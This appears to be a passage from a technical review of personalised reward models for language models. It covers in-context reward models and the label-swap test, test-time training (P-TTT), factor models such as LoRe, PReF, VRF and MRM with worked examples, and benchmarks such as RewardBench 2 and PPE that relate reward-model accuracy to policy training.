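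ICRM can also supply rewards for training a policy. Hong and colleagues gave it eight pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions as examples and used its rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The policy's accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 rose from 37.2% to 53.8%. It reached 51.4% when the rewards came from a fixed Bradley-Terry model and 50.4% when they came from a program that checked the final answers. The lead over the fixed model is 12 problems, and the policy reached only 50.2% when trained with a version of ICRM that had a stronger penalty.

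The reward in this experiment was the utility multiplied by softplus(s), a formula Hong and colleagues call a heuristic. Utilities have no fixed zero point, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves μ unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking of the rewards. For example, utilities of 1 and 2 with multipliers of 1.5 and 1 give rewards of 1.5 and 2. If both utilities were 10 points higher, the rewards would be 16.5 and 12.

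### The label-swap test

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in-context reward models hardly react to the labels on a user's past choices. The researchers trained these models from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets of simulated users, giving the model four past choices for each prediction. In the simplest dataset, UF-P-2, one kind of user always prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one.

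The label-swap test starts from a prediction that the model got right. The researchers swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in one or more of the four examples and leave the text unchanged. To ensure that the correct answer changes, they keep a swapped history only if at least one simulated user could have produced it and every such user would prefer the other response in the test pair. Suppose the original labels fit only the user who values helpfulness. Swapping all four might produce a history that fits only the user who values honesty, and the researchers would keep it if that user prefers the other response. Swapping two might produce a history that fits neither user, and they would discard it.

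The flip rate is calculated by taking the share of valid swaps that change each initially correct prediction, then averaging those shares. A model that inferred the preference perfectly would score 100%, and one that ignored the labels would score 0%. The in-context models averaged 14.05%, so they usually kept their original prediction after the user's apparent preference had reversed.

The models did use the examples. On the UF-P-2 training data, adding them raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1% and the Llama model's from 49.6% to 99.8%. On new prompts, however, their accuracy was only 53.3% and 51.9% respectively, so the models had mostly memorised answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

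The dataset makes that shortcut easy. Each item's four examples come from a pool of 100 pairs, which allows about 3.9 million different sets, while UF-P-2 has only 7,516 training items. The questions in the examples are therefore almost enough to identify each item, and a model could memorise its answer without using the labels. The study did not test this explanation, for instance by training with the labels removed.

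The low accuracy on new prompts also affects how the flip rate should be interpreted. Guessing would get half of the UF-P-2 predictions right, so many of the correct predictions were probably luck. If such a prediction stays the same after a swap, the model may never have learned the user's preference. The Qwen model's flip rate was 6.8% on UF-P-2 and 20.8% on UF-P-4, which has four kinds of user. Its accuracy was higher on UF-P-4, at 60.5%.

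Telling the model to use the labels did not solve the problem. In both training and testing, Wang and colleagues added an instruction that the labels, not the order of the responses, specify the user's preference. The flip rate on UF-P-2 rose slightly, to 9.0%, but on UF-P-4 it fell to 8.2% and accuracy dropped by almost two points.

### Writing the choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues propose storing the user's choices in the model's parameters. Test-time training adjusts a small part of a network while it is in use. Their version, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), makes this adjustment with a formula that depends directly on the labels.

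In every sixth layer, P-TTT adjusts one weight matrix, W, for each user. This matrix multiplies a vector k that the network computes from the text. At the last token of a response, k summarises the prompt and the whole response. For each past choice, P-TTT updates the matrix as follows:

W_new = W_old + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ come from the chosen and rejected responses, and η is the step size. The direction v comes from the weights that compute the model's final score. The update is a gradient step with a closed-form formula, so it doesn't need the slow backward pass of ordinary training. The model then scores new responses with the updated matrix, without the examples in its input.

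In a simplified network with one such layer, the update changes the score of a new response with vector k by:

change in score = c · Σ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k

The constant c is positive if v points towards higher scores. A response's score rises if its vector is more similar to those of chosen responses than to those of rejected ones.

Suppose each vector has two components, for plain language and technical detail, and c is 1. The user once chose a plain response, (1, 0), over a technical one, (0, 1), so the difference is (1, −1). For the warfarin question, suppose technical response A is (0.2, 0.9) and plain response B is (0.8, 0.3). A's score changes by 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and B's by 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5, so B gains 1.2 points relative to A. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels makes the difference (−1, 1), so B loses 1.2 points relative to A. With more examples, swapping every pair of labels reverses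 the whole adjustment because every term in the sum changes sign.

Swapping the labels may still leave the final prediction unchanged, because the model also has a default ranking learned from all users. If the default favours A by 0.5, B leads by 0.7 with the original labels and trails by 1.7 after the swap. If the default favours B by 2.0, B wins either way. The proof also covers only one layer and a swap of every label. In the label-swap test, P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%.

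It was also more accurate on new prompts. The table shows results for the Qwen model. MRM, the strongest earlier method overall, represents each user as a set of weights on shared reward functions.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Examples in the input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

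Across both models and all three datasets, P-TTT beat the best alternative by an average of 3.9 points. When Wang and colleagues replaced its preference objective with text prediction, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%, so the gain came from using the labels and not merely from adjusting weights. P-TTT scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as ordinary in-context models because it left the examples out of the input, and putting them back changed accuracy by less than half a point.

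The largest gain over in-context models came on UF-P-2, where the model only has to use the four examples to distinguish two kinds of user, both of which also appear in the training data. The comparison may also understate how well in-context methods can perform. PLUS, which summarises a user's history as text, scored only 51.8% on UF-P-2 with the Qwen model, whereas Nam and colleagues reported 69.4% for it on simulated users who valued the same two qualities. Much of the methods' apparent weakness could therefore come from the small models or the training setup.

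### How far the two studies conflict

The figures of 89% and 14% come from very different experiments.

| Design | Hong and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 to 4 billion parameters | 0.5 to 1 billion parameters |
| Starting model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
| Examples per prediction in tests | 1 to 64 | 4 |
| Training labels | One standard throughout | Simulated users who disagree |
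| Preferences under reversal | Safety, helpfulness and honesty in general | Individual quality ratings and mixtures of reward models |
| Predictions counted | All | Only initially correct ones |

Harmful and harmless responses are usually easy to tell apart, and 64 examples leave little doubt about which kind is labelled as preferred. The more helpful of two acceptable responses is harder to identify from four examples. The 89% is also the highest accuracy in its test, whereas the 14% is an average.

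In an experiment that brings the two studies closer together, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which Wang and colleagues' in-context models also use. On mixed safety preferences with 32 examples, this model was an average of 26 points from the ideal. A model that followed the reversed preference on half of the pairs, whatever the examples showed, would be 27 points away. Adding the second output without the penalty reduced the error only to 25 points. A penalty of constant weight reduced it to 14 points, and one that weakened as the number of examples grew reduced it to 10.

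In both studies, ordinary training on examples worked poorly, and the penalty may explain much of ICRM's success. It might prevent the model's default ranking from becoming so strong that examples cannot change it. But Hong and colleagues did not report accuracy on fully reversed labels for the versions without the penalty. Neither study applied the label-swap test to ICRM.

Model size may also contribute, but it cannot explain the 89% on its own. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in ordinary classification tasks and found that only large models changed their predictions. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight sentiment classification examples with reversed labels to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, twice the size of the larger ICRM. Its accuracy fell from above 90% to about 48%, which is close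 to chance and far from a full reversal.

The starting model may also matter. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction training weakens a model's ability to follow reversed labels. Fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels partly restored this ability, although the training included no reversed labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with examples in the input helped a model handle reversed answers on a reasoning task. This evidence is indirect, because those tests reversed the meaning of words such as "positive" and "yes", whereas a user with unusual tastes does not change what "chosen" means.

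Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem may be intrinsic to in-context learning. A theoretical result by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, counts against this. They analysed a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that relates different pieces of its input. Given N past choices, the layer predicts:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((1/N) Σ zᵢ φᵢᵀ U φ)

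Here φ is the difference between the features of A and B, φᵢ is the same difference for past pair i, and U is a learned matrix. The label zᵢ is +1 if the user chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. Swapping every label changes the sign of the sum and turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.2. Without changing its weights, a network can therefore follow labels in its input much as P-TTT does, although ordinary training may not teach it to.

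Whether a model learns to use a person's past choices could depend on its training data. Hong and colleagues treated their data as reflecting one consistent standard, so a model could have learned to predict most labels while ignoring the examples. That makes its response to reversed labels more surprising. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on many synthetic users, some with opposite tastes, such as users who like positive film reviews and users who like negative ones. They argue that as well as varied users, training needs choices consistent enough to rule out shortcuts. A vaguely described user might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next, so they had a language model add details to each description until the description determined such choices.

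FSPO trains the policy directly and treats changes in its response probabilities as an implicit reward. Given four examples from a synthetic user in the training data, it wrote film and book reviews that beat the original model's in 78.4% of comparisons, against 66.6% for the original model given the same examples. In a study with 50 real people, FSPO beat the original model 68.2% of the time on general questions. Some of that gain may come from better answers overall. With synthetic users, a model given ordinary preference training with the same loss won 72.4% of comparisons on such questions, while FSPO won 82.6%. Singh and colleagues did not run a label-swap test.

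### What choices leave out

Choices also don't show how strong each preference is. Sun and colleagues show that this biases their simplified layer's predictions for new kinds of user, however many choices it is given. The probability of a choice varies nonlinearly with the strength of the preference, and the layer's single matrix cannot correct for this for every user. In a simulation, accuracy was 93.6% for familiar kinds of user but 78.3% for new ones.

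They propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the strength of a preference is proportional to the average choice, with each choice coded as +1 or −1, divided by the average response time. Adding response times raised accuracy for new kinds of user in the simulation to 89.1%. In an experiment in which 42 people chose between foods, adding them raised accuracy for new participants from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples.

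Sun and colleagues conclude that a system cannot adapt correctly from choices alone, but their proof covers only the simplified layer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of one person's choices could also estimate the strength of their preferences, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Response times are harder to use with chatbots, because the method averages times over several people with identical preferences, and the time someone takes to compare two long answers depends heavily on reading speed.

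*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected richer information from 32 trained annotators. Each judged 100 pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option, and later explained the decisions aloud while watching a replay. Language models then predicted each person's other judgements from up to eight examples. Information about the person improved accuracy by up to 9.9 points, and spoken reasons helped most. Adding records of what people had looked at, and for how long, often reduced accuracy. Predictions were least accurate for people who often chose "neutral" and those whose judgements differed most from the consensus.

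## Describing each user by weights on shared reward components

P-TTT adjusts several large matrices for each user. A more compact approach describes each user with a short list of weights, typically two to twelve of them. The reward model scores every response on a few components that all users share, such as concision, and multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much the user cares about that component. Everyone's choices help train the components, so a new user only has to make enough choices to determine their own weights.

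### A weighted sum

In this factor model, the reward that user u assigns to response y to prompt x is:

r_u(x, y) = Σ w_{u,k} φ_k(x, y)

Here φ_k(x, y) is the response's score on component k, and w_{u,k} is the user's weight on that component. Suppose the components are concision and technical depth. Response 1 scores 0.9 for concision and 0.2 for depth, while response 2 scores 0.3 for concision and 0.9 for depth. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between their rewards into the probability that the user prefers one to the other.

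| Weights (concision, depth) | Reward for reply 1 | Reward for reply 2 | Probability of choosing reply 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 0.62 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85 | 0.15 + 1.8 = 1.95 | 0.25 |

The first user prefers reply 1 and the second prefers reply 2, although each reply's component scores are the same for both users. A weighted rubric works similarly, but someone has to write its criteria, whereas this method learns both the components and the weights from people's choices.

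The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a large table of users and items by assuming that a few factors explain most of it. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes the components with a neural network, because a language model's items would be every possible prompt and response, which are too many to list in a table. An existing reward model converts each response into 4,096 numbers, and one added layer converts those into component scores. Training adjusts the added layer and all the users' weights together to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, LoRe keeps the components fixed and fits only that user's weights.

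The learned components need not match qualities that people have names for. In the example, the model could instead learn concision plus depth as one component and concision minus depth as the other. Reply 1 would then score 1.1 and 0.7, and reply 2 would score 1.2 and −0.6. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the first user's rewards would still be 2.0 and 1.5, so no one could tell from users' choices which pair of components is right.

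*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) found that this ambiguity makes training unstable. Its method, PReF, starts from a standard factorisation of the table of choices and penalises large weights. The researchers tested PReF on simulated users who each had two traits, such as a preference for short answers. GPT-4 then labelled each component based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" closely resembled the traits assigned to the users.

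LoRe restricts the weights more tightly than PReF does. In LoRe, a user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so representing a user who dislikes something most people like requires a separate component that rewards its absence.

### Learning a new user's weights

Reply 1 scores 0.6 higher than reply 2 on concision and 0.7 lower on depth. A user with positive weights therefore prefers reply 1 if their weight on concision is more than 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 times their weight on depth. Suppose the user with weights (2, 1) is new and always picks the reply with the higher reward. Three choices narrow the ratio of the weights to between 1.8 and 2.5.

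| First reply minus second (concision, depth) | Choice | Ratio of concision weight to depth weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.7) | First | Above 1.17 |
| (0.4, −1.0) | Second | Below 2.5 |
| (0.5, −0.9) | First | Above 1.8 |

Real users don't always choose the reply with the higher reward. The rewards in the third pair differ by only 0.1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the user a 48% chance of choosing the lower-reward reply. Developers therefore fit the weights to all of the user's choices together, which is ordinary logistic regression once the components are fixed. The size of the weights determines how consistent the choices are. A user with weights (20, 10) ranks replies the same way as one with (2, 1) but would choose reply 1 over reply 2 more than 99% of the time.

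PReF also chooses each new question, using the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain given the answers so far. After an answer about the pair that differs by (0.6, −0.7), the most useful new difference is at right angles to it, in the direction (0.7, 0.6), so one response should be both more concise and more technical than the other. PReF then generates two responses with roughly that difference. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

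Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using components learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts, and PReF learned that volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. For the other 15 prompts, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study did not include answers adapted to a different person, so part of the gain may come from changes most people would like.

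A practical drawback of PReF is that its training requires many people to judge the same pairs of responses. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so the researchers had language models play the users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. On this partly synthetic data, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones in 76.7% of comparisons after five choices, compared with 61.9% for responses based on instructions the participants had written themselves.

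### Vectors, prototypes and uncertain weights

Other methods also describe each user with a short set of numbers, but produce or use those numbers differently. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which replaces the weights with a latent vector, z. An encoder network reads a few of the user's labelled choices and outputs a probability distribution over z. A second network takes a response and a value of z drawn from that distribution and outputs a reward. The second network learns how to combine these two inputs, so the reward need not be a weighted sum.

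VPL is trained to raise the probability of the user's other choices, with a penalty for moving the distribution of z far from a fixed starting distribution. The only extra information it needs compared with ordinary reward modelling is which choices came from the same person. A new user's choices pass through the encoder once, with no fitting. However, VPL gained little from additional choices in a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated users. Its win rate over an unpersonalised model was 78% after 5 choices and 80% after both 10 and 20, while PReF's rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%.

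*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by an ideal point. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that people prefer whichever option is closest to an ideal they have in mind. In PAL, a user's ideal is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share. Suppose one prototype is at (1.0, 0.2) for concision and depth, and another is at (0.2, 1.0). A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of (0.8, 0.4). The squared distance to this ideal is 0.05 for reply 1 and 0.50 for reply 2, so the user prefers reply 1.

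An ideal point can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something, as can the attribute targets of Adams and colleagues. PAL measures distance in a learned space, whose axes need not be as simple as concision and depth. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the factor model.

Variational reward factorization (VRF) keeps the weighted sum but allows for uncertainty about the user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use an encoder that turns each choice into an estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². They combine the estimates like this:

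μ = Σ(μᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

σ² = 1 / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

For example, an estimate of 1.0 with a variance of 1 and an estimate of 0.0 with a variance of 0.25 combine to give 0.2 with a variance of 0.2. The more certain estimate counts four times as much. Each component also has a mean and a variance in this space, and the user's weight on a component increases as the user's distribution and the component's become more alike.

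The combined variance falls with every choice, whether or not the choices agree, because the formula has no term for the distance between their means. Two contradictory choices therefore reduce the estimated uncertainty as much as two consistent ones, unless the encoder gives them larger variances. ICRM's precision τ has a similar limitation.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the components score a pair differently. It divides the predicted difference in reward by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the components' separate differences. If two equally weighted components give differences of +2 and −1, the average is 0.5 and s² is 2.25. The division reduces the difference to 0.36 and the predicted probability from 0.62 to 0.59. This adjustment depends on the weights but not on how certain they are, so a user known to value both components equally gets the same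 reduction as one whose equal weights are a guess.

In *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) instead trains the starting point for a new user's weights. Training repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new user. For each training user, the model starts from common weights, takes one gradient step on a tenth of that user's choices and measures its loss on the rest. It then adjusts the common weights and the components to reduce that loss.

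Suppose the common weights are (1, 1) and a new user chooses reply 1 over reply 2. The model had given that choice a probability of 0.475. With a step size of 1, the gradient step adds 0.525 × (0.6, −0.7) to the weights, which become about (1.32, 0.63). Reply 1's reward is now 0.35 higher than reply 2's, where before it was 0.10 lower. The common weights are a good starting point if such a step also improves predictions of the user's other choices.

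MRM also gives more weight in training to users whose choices it predicts badly. This raised average accuracy on new PRISM users only slightly, from 64.5% to 64.9%. Accuracy dropped to 63.1% when the researchers removed the training for fast adaptation. MRM uses two components, and adding more brought no noticeable improvement.

### Seen and unseen users

Chen and colleagues distinguish two tests of a personalised reward model. Seen accuracy measures how well the model predicts choices between new response pairs for people whose earlier choices helped to train it. Unseen accuracy measures the same thing for people who were absent from training and supply a few choices afterwards, which is closer to the situation of a company with new customers.

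Cai and colleagues ran both tests on PRISM and on Reddit TL;DR, in which people choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They split 1,287 PRISM users and 40 TL;DR annotators into seen and unseen groups of equal size. The fixed model is an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices.

| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Examples per user* | *about 3 dialogues* | *about 3 dialogues* | *150 pairs* | *50 pairs* |
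| Fixed model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| MRM | 64.8% | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| MRM, newer base model | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.7% | 69.8% |

MRM was the most accurate method, but only slightly more accurate than a fixed model that uses no information about the user. The last row uses response features from a newer reward model than the other methods used. With the same features, MRM beat the fixed model by 0.7 points on unseen PRISM users and by 1.3 on unseen TL;DR users. PAL and LoRe did worse than the fixed model on PRISM.

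The methods performed almost the same on seen and unseen users. The weights may contribute little for anyone, or the methods may adapt very well to new people. The first explanation seems more likely, because the fixed model has no gap between the two groups either, and the methods improve on it only slightly on PRISM.

With MRM, accuracy for the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest scores was 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. Each user had only about three test dialogues, so some would have scored below 50% through bad luck alone. The figure therefore does not show that the model consistently misjudges the same people.

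Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller base model, Qwen3-0.6B, and added PersonalLLM. The PersonalLLM figures are for its most varied set of simulated users.

| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | PersonalLLM, seen | PersonalLLM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pairs per user* | *9* | *10* | *150* | *50* | *45* | *9* |
| Fixed model | 60.0% | 60.2% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
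| VPL | 59.6% | 58.8% | 58.7% | 56.7% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 60.6% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 60.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% | 61.0% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| VRF | 62.1% | 61.6% | 63.3% | 62.4% | 95.6% | 95.1% |

VRF beat the fixed model by 4.6 points on unseen PersonalLLM users but by only 1.4 on unseen PRISM users and 2.0 on unseen TL;DR users. PersonalLLM suits these methods unusually well because it simulates each user as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which guarantees that the factor model's main assumption holds. The fixed model's accuracy of about 90% also shows that the simulated users mostly agree. Each test pair contains the responses that one user ranks best and worst out of eight, and most users rank such extremes the same way.

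PersonalLLM also shows the risk of overfitting to a few choices. PReF's accuracy was 94.4% for seen users, with 45 choices each, but 81.1% for unseen users, with 9 each. The fixed model would have been more accurate for those unseen users.

The largest reported gain on PRISM has not been replicated. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe was 71.0% accurate for both seen and unseen users, compared with 64.0% and 61.0%, respectively, for a fixed model. Cai and colleagues used features from the same pretrained reward model and divided the users in a similar way, but they found LoRe only about 63% accurate and do not explain the difference. Lee and colleagues reported an even lower figure, which may be partly due to their smaller base model.

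Lee and colleagues also checked whether better predictions lead to better answers. GPT-5 mini wrote eight responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. GPT-5.1 was given a description of the user and compared each pick with the fixed model's pick. VRF's picks won more often than those of the other personalised methods, even for users with only three to five choices, but no real users judged the results. VRF also computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds to fit theirs. These times exclude the time the base model needs to process the user's choices.

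### Why training users have to differ

Adding more training users does not help if they all want the same thing. Suppose everyone in the training data has weights proportional to (2, 1). Their choices depend only on twice the concision score plus the depth score, which is 1.5 for reply 2. The true component scores of reply 2 are (0.3, 0.9), but scores of (0.65, 0.2) would also give 1.5 and fit the data equally well. For the user with weights (0.5, 2), the true scores make reply 2 worth 1.95, so it beats reply 1, which is worth 0.85. The other scores make reply 2 worth only 0.73, so it loses. Training data from a few users with weights like these would help distinguish the two sets of scores.

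*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem. In each round, a system receives a prompt from one of its users, offers several responses, observes which one the user picks, and refits the components and weights. Its regret for that round is the value to the user of the best available response minus the value of the response that the model ranks first. If the model ranks reply 1 first for the user with weights (0.5, 2), the regret is 1.95 − 0.85 = 1.10.

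The theorem requires the users' weights to reveal every error in the components that could change which response is best for someone. Weights that span all directions are sufficient, because any change in the component scores then changes at least one user's rewards. With two components, this takes two users whose weights are not proportional, such as (2, 1) and (0.5, 2).

If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even without deliberate exploration. Otherwise, Kang proves that in the worst case total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

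The second half of the theorem seems less useful than the first. Kang measures regret only for the users whose choices train the model. If they all have weights proportional to (2, 1), confusing (0.3, 0.9) with (0.65, 0.2) does no harm, because it changes none of their rewards. More generally, an error that these users' choices could never reveal would not change the best response for any of them. The condition seems to hold automatically for a fixed group of users, given the theorem's other assumptions. Kang's formal result for learning from a fixed dataset does not assume it. Diversity matters most for users who join later, whom the theorem doesn't cover.

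The other assumptions are also strong. The set of users must be finite, each user's weights must never change, and their rewards must follow the factor model exactly. For every user and almost every prompt, one response must be better than all the others by at least some minimum amount. Real requests often have several answers that a user would like about equally, and people's tastes change. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that MRM also assumes fixed preferences, and note that existing datasets mostly record preferences at a single point in time.

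A fixed limit on regret can also be very high. Kang ran simulations with ten users and ten components for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, whereas PRISM users supplied about ten each. Regret levelled off in all three runs, but in one the model was still making occasional mistakes after 379,000 rounds.

Data collectors therefore have reason to seek out training users with different tastes. However, Chen and colleagues argue that many preference datasets contain little real disagreement because annotators had to follow rigid guidelines about which response to prefer.

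## What accuracy on preference pairs says about training

Most results for personalised reward models are accuracies on held-out preference pairs. Developers compare ordinary reward models in the same way, usually on public benchmarks. They need a good policy, but training one with every candidate reward model would cost too much, so they use accuracy to predict how the policy would turn out. Since 2024, several teams have tested these predictions by training policies with reward models of known accuracy. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well and those of reinforcement learning poorly.

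### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected response. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests later used to evaluate the trained policies, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is.

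In five of the six categories, each prompt has four responses, one of them right. The reward model must score that response highest, so guessing gets 25%. The last column shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model tested, which averaged 84.1%.

| Category | Prompts | What makes a response right | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judge it accurate | 84.6% |
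| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority answer from several models, with a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric for that kind of request requires | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt, while the others answer a slightly altered version | 98.4% |
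| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 81.2% |

The ties category contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For full marks, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best and worst correct answers. A policy trained on a large gap between "red" and "green" would stop giving one of them for no good reason. Ties is the only category in which the size of a score difference matters. The final score is an unweighted average of the six categories, so the 102 ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

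Malik and colleagues chose tasks with correct answers so that the benchmark would not favour one group's tastes. It therefore omits most preferences that change with context, and these have to be measured with separate steering tests.

### Good selectors, poor trainers

To test best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. The team chose a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

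They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Its average on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
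| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while the nine matched models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B started from the same base model, so differences in later training were enough to cause the mismatch.

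Among the nine matched reward models, the benchmark score made no visible difference to the quality of the resulting policies. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score, 55.6. The deliberately bad reward models did score low, so the benchmark can rule out bad ones even if it cannot rank the good ones. The policies may have looked similar partly because the team reported each one's best checkpoint, which hides any damage from training for too long.

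Other benchmarks have the same problem. On RM-Bench, which tests how far style affects judgements of correctness, the Llama-based models scored 70.1% to 71.2% and the nine matched models scored 65.9% to 69.1%. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. They tried only one starting policy and did not establish why the mismatch does so much harm.

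### Twelve measurements and nine trained policies

An earlier benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tested several alternatives to accuracy (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). It has two datasets. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of responses by 20 chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from one model, and a program marked each response right or wrong.

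| Data | Measurement | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | Accuracy | Agreement with each vote |
| Human votes | Spearman and Kendall correlations (two measurements) | Agreement on the overall ranking of the 20 chatbots |
| Human votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Agreement on how often each chatbot beats each of the others |
| Human votes | Separability, confidence agreement and Brier score (three measurements) | Whether the reward model's confidence in its rankings is justified |
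| Right and wrong answers | Accuracy | How often a right answer outscores a wrong one in sampled pairs |
| Right and wrong answers | Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones overall |
| Right and wrong answers | Maximum score, end score and error (three measurements) | How good the selected answer is as the number of samples rises to 32 |

To find out which of the 12 measurements mattered, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine popular reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring response was the chosen response and a randomly picked one was the rejected response. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without sampling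 new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

The trained policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the reward models.

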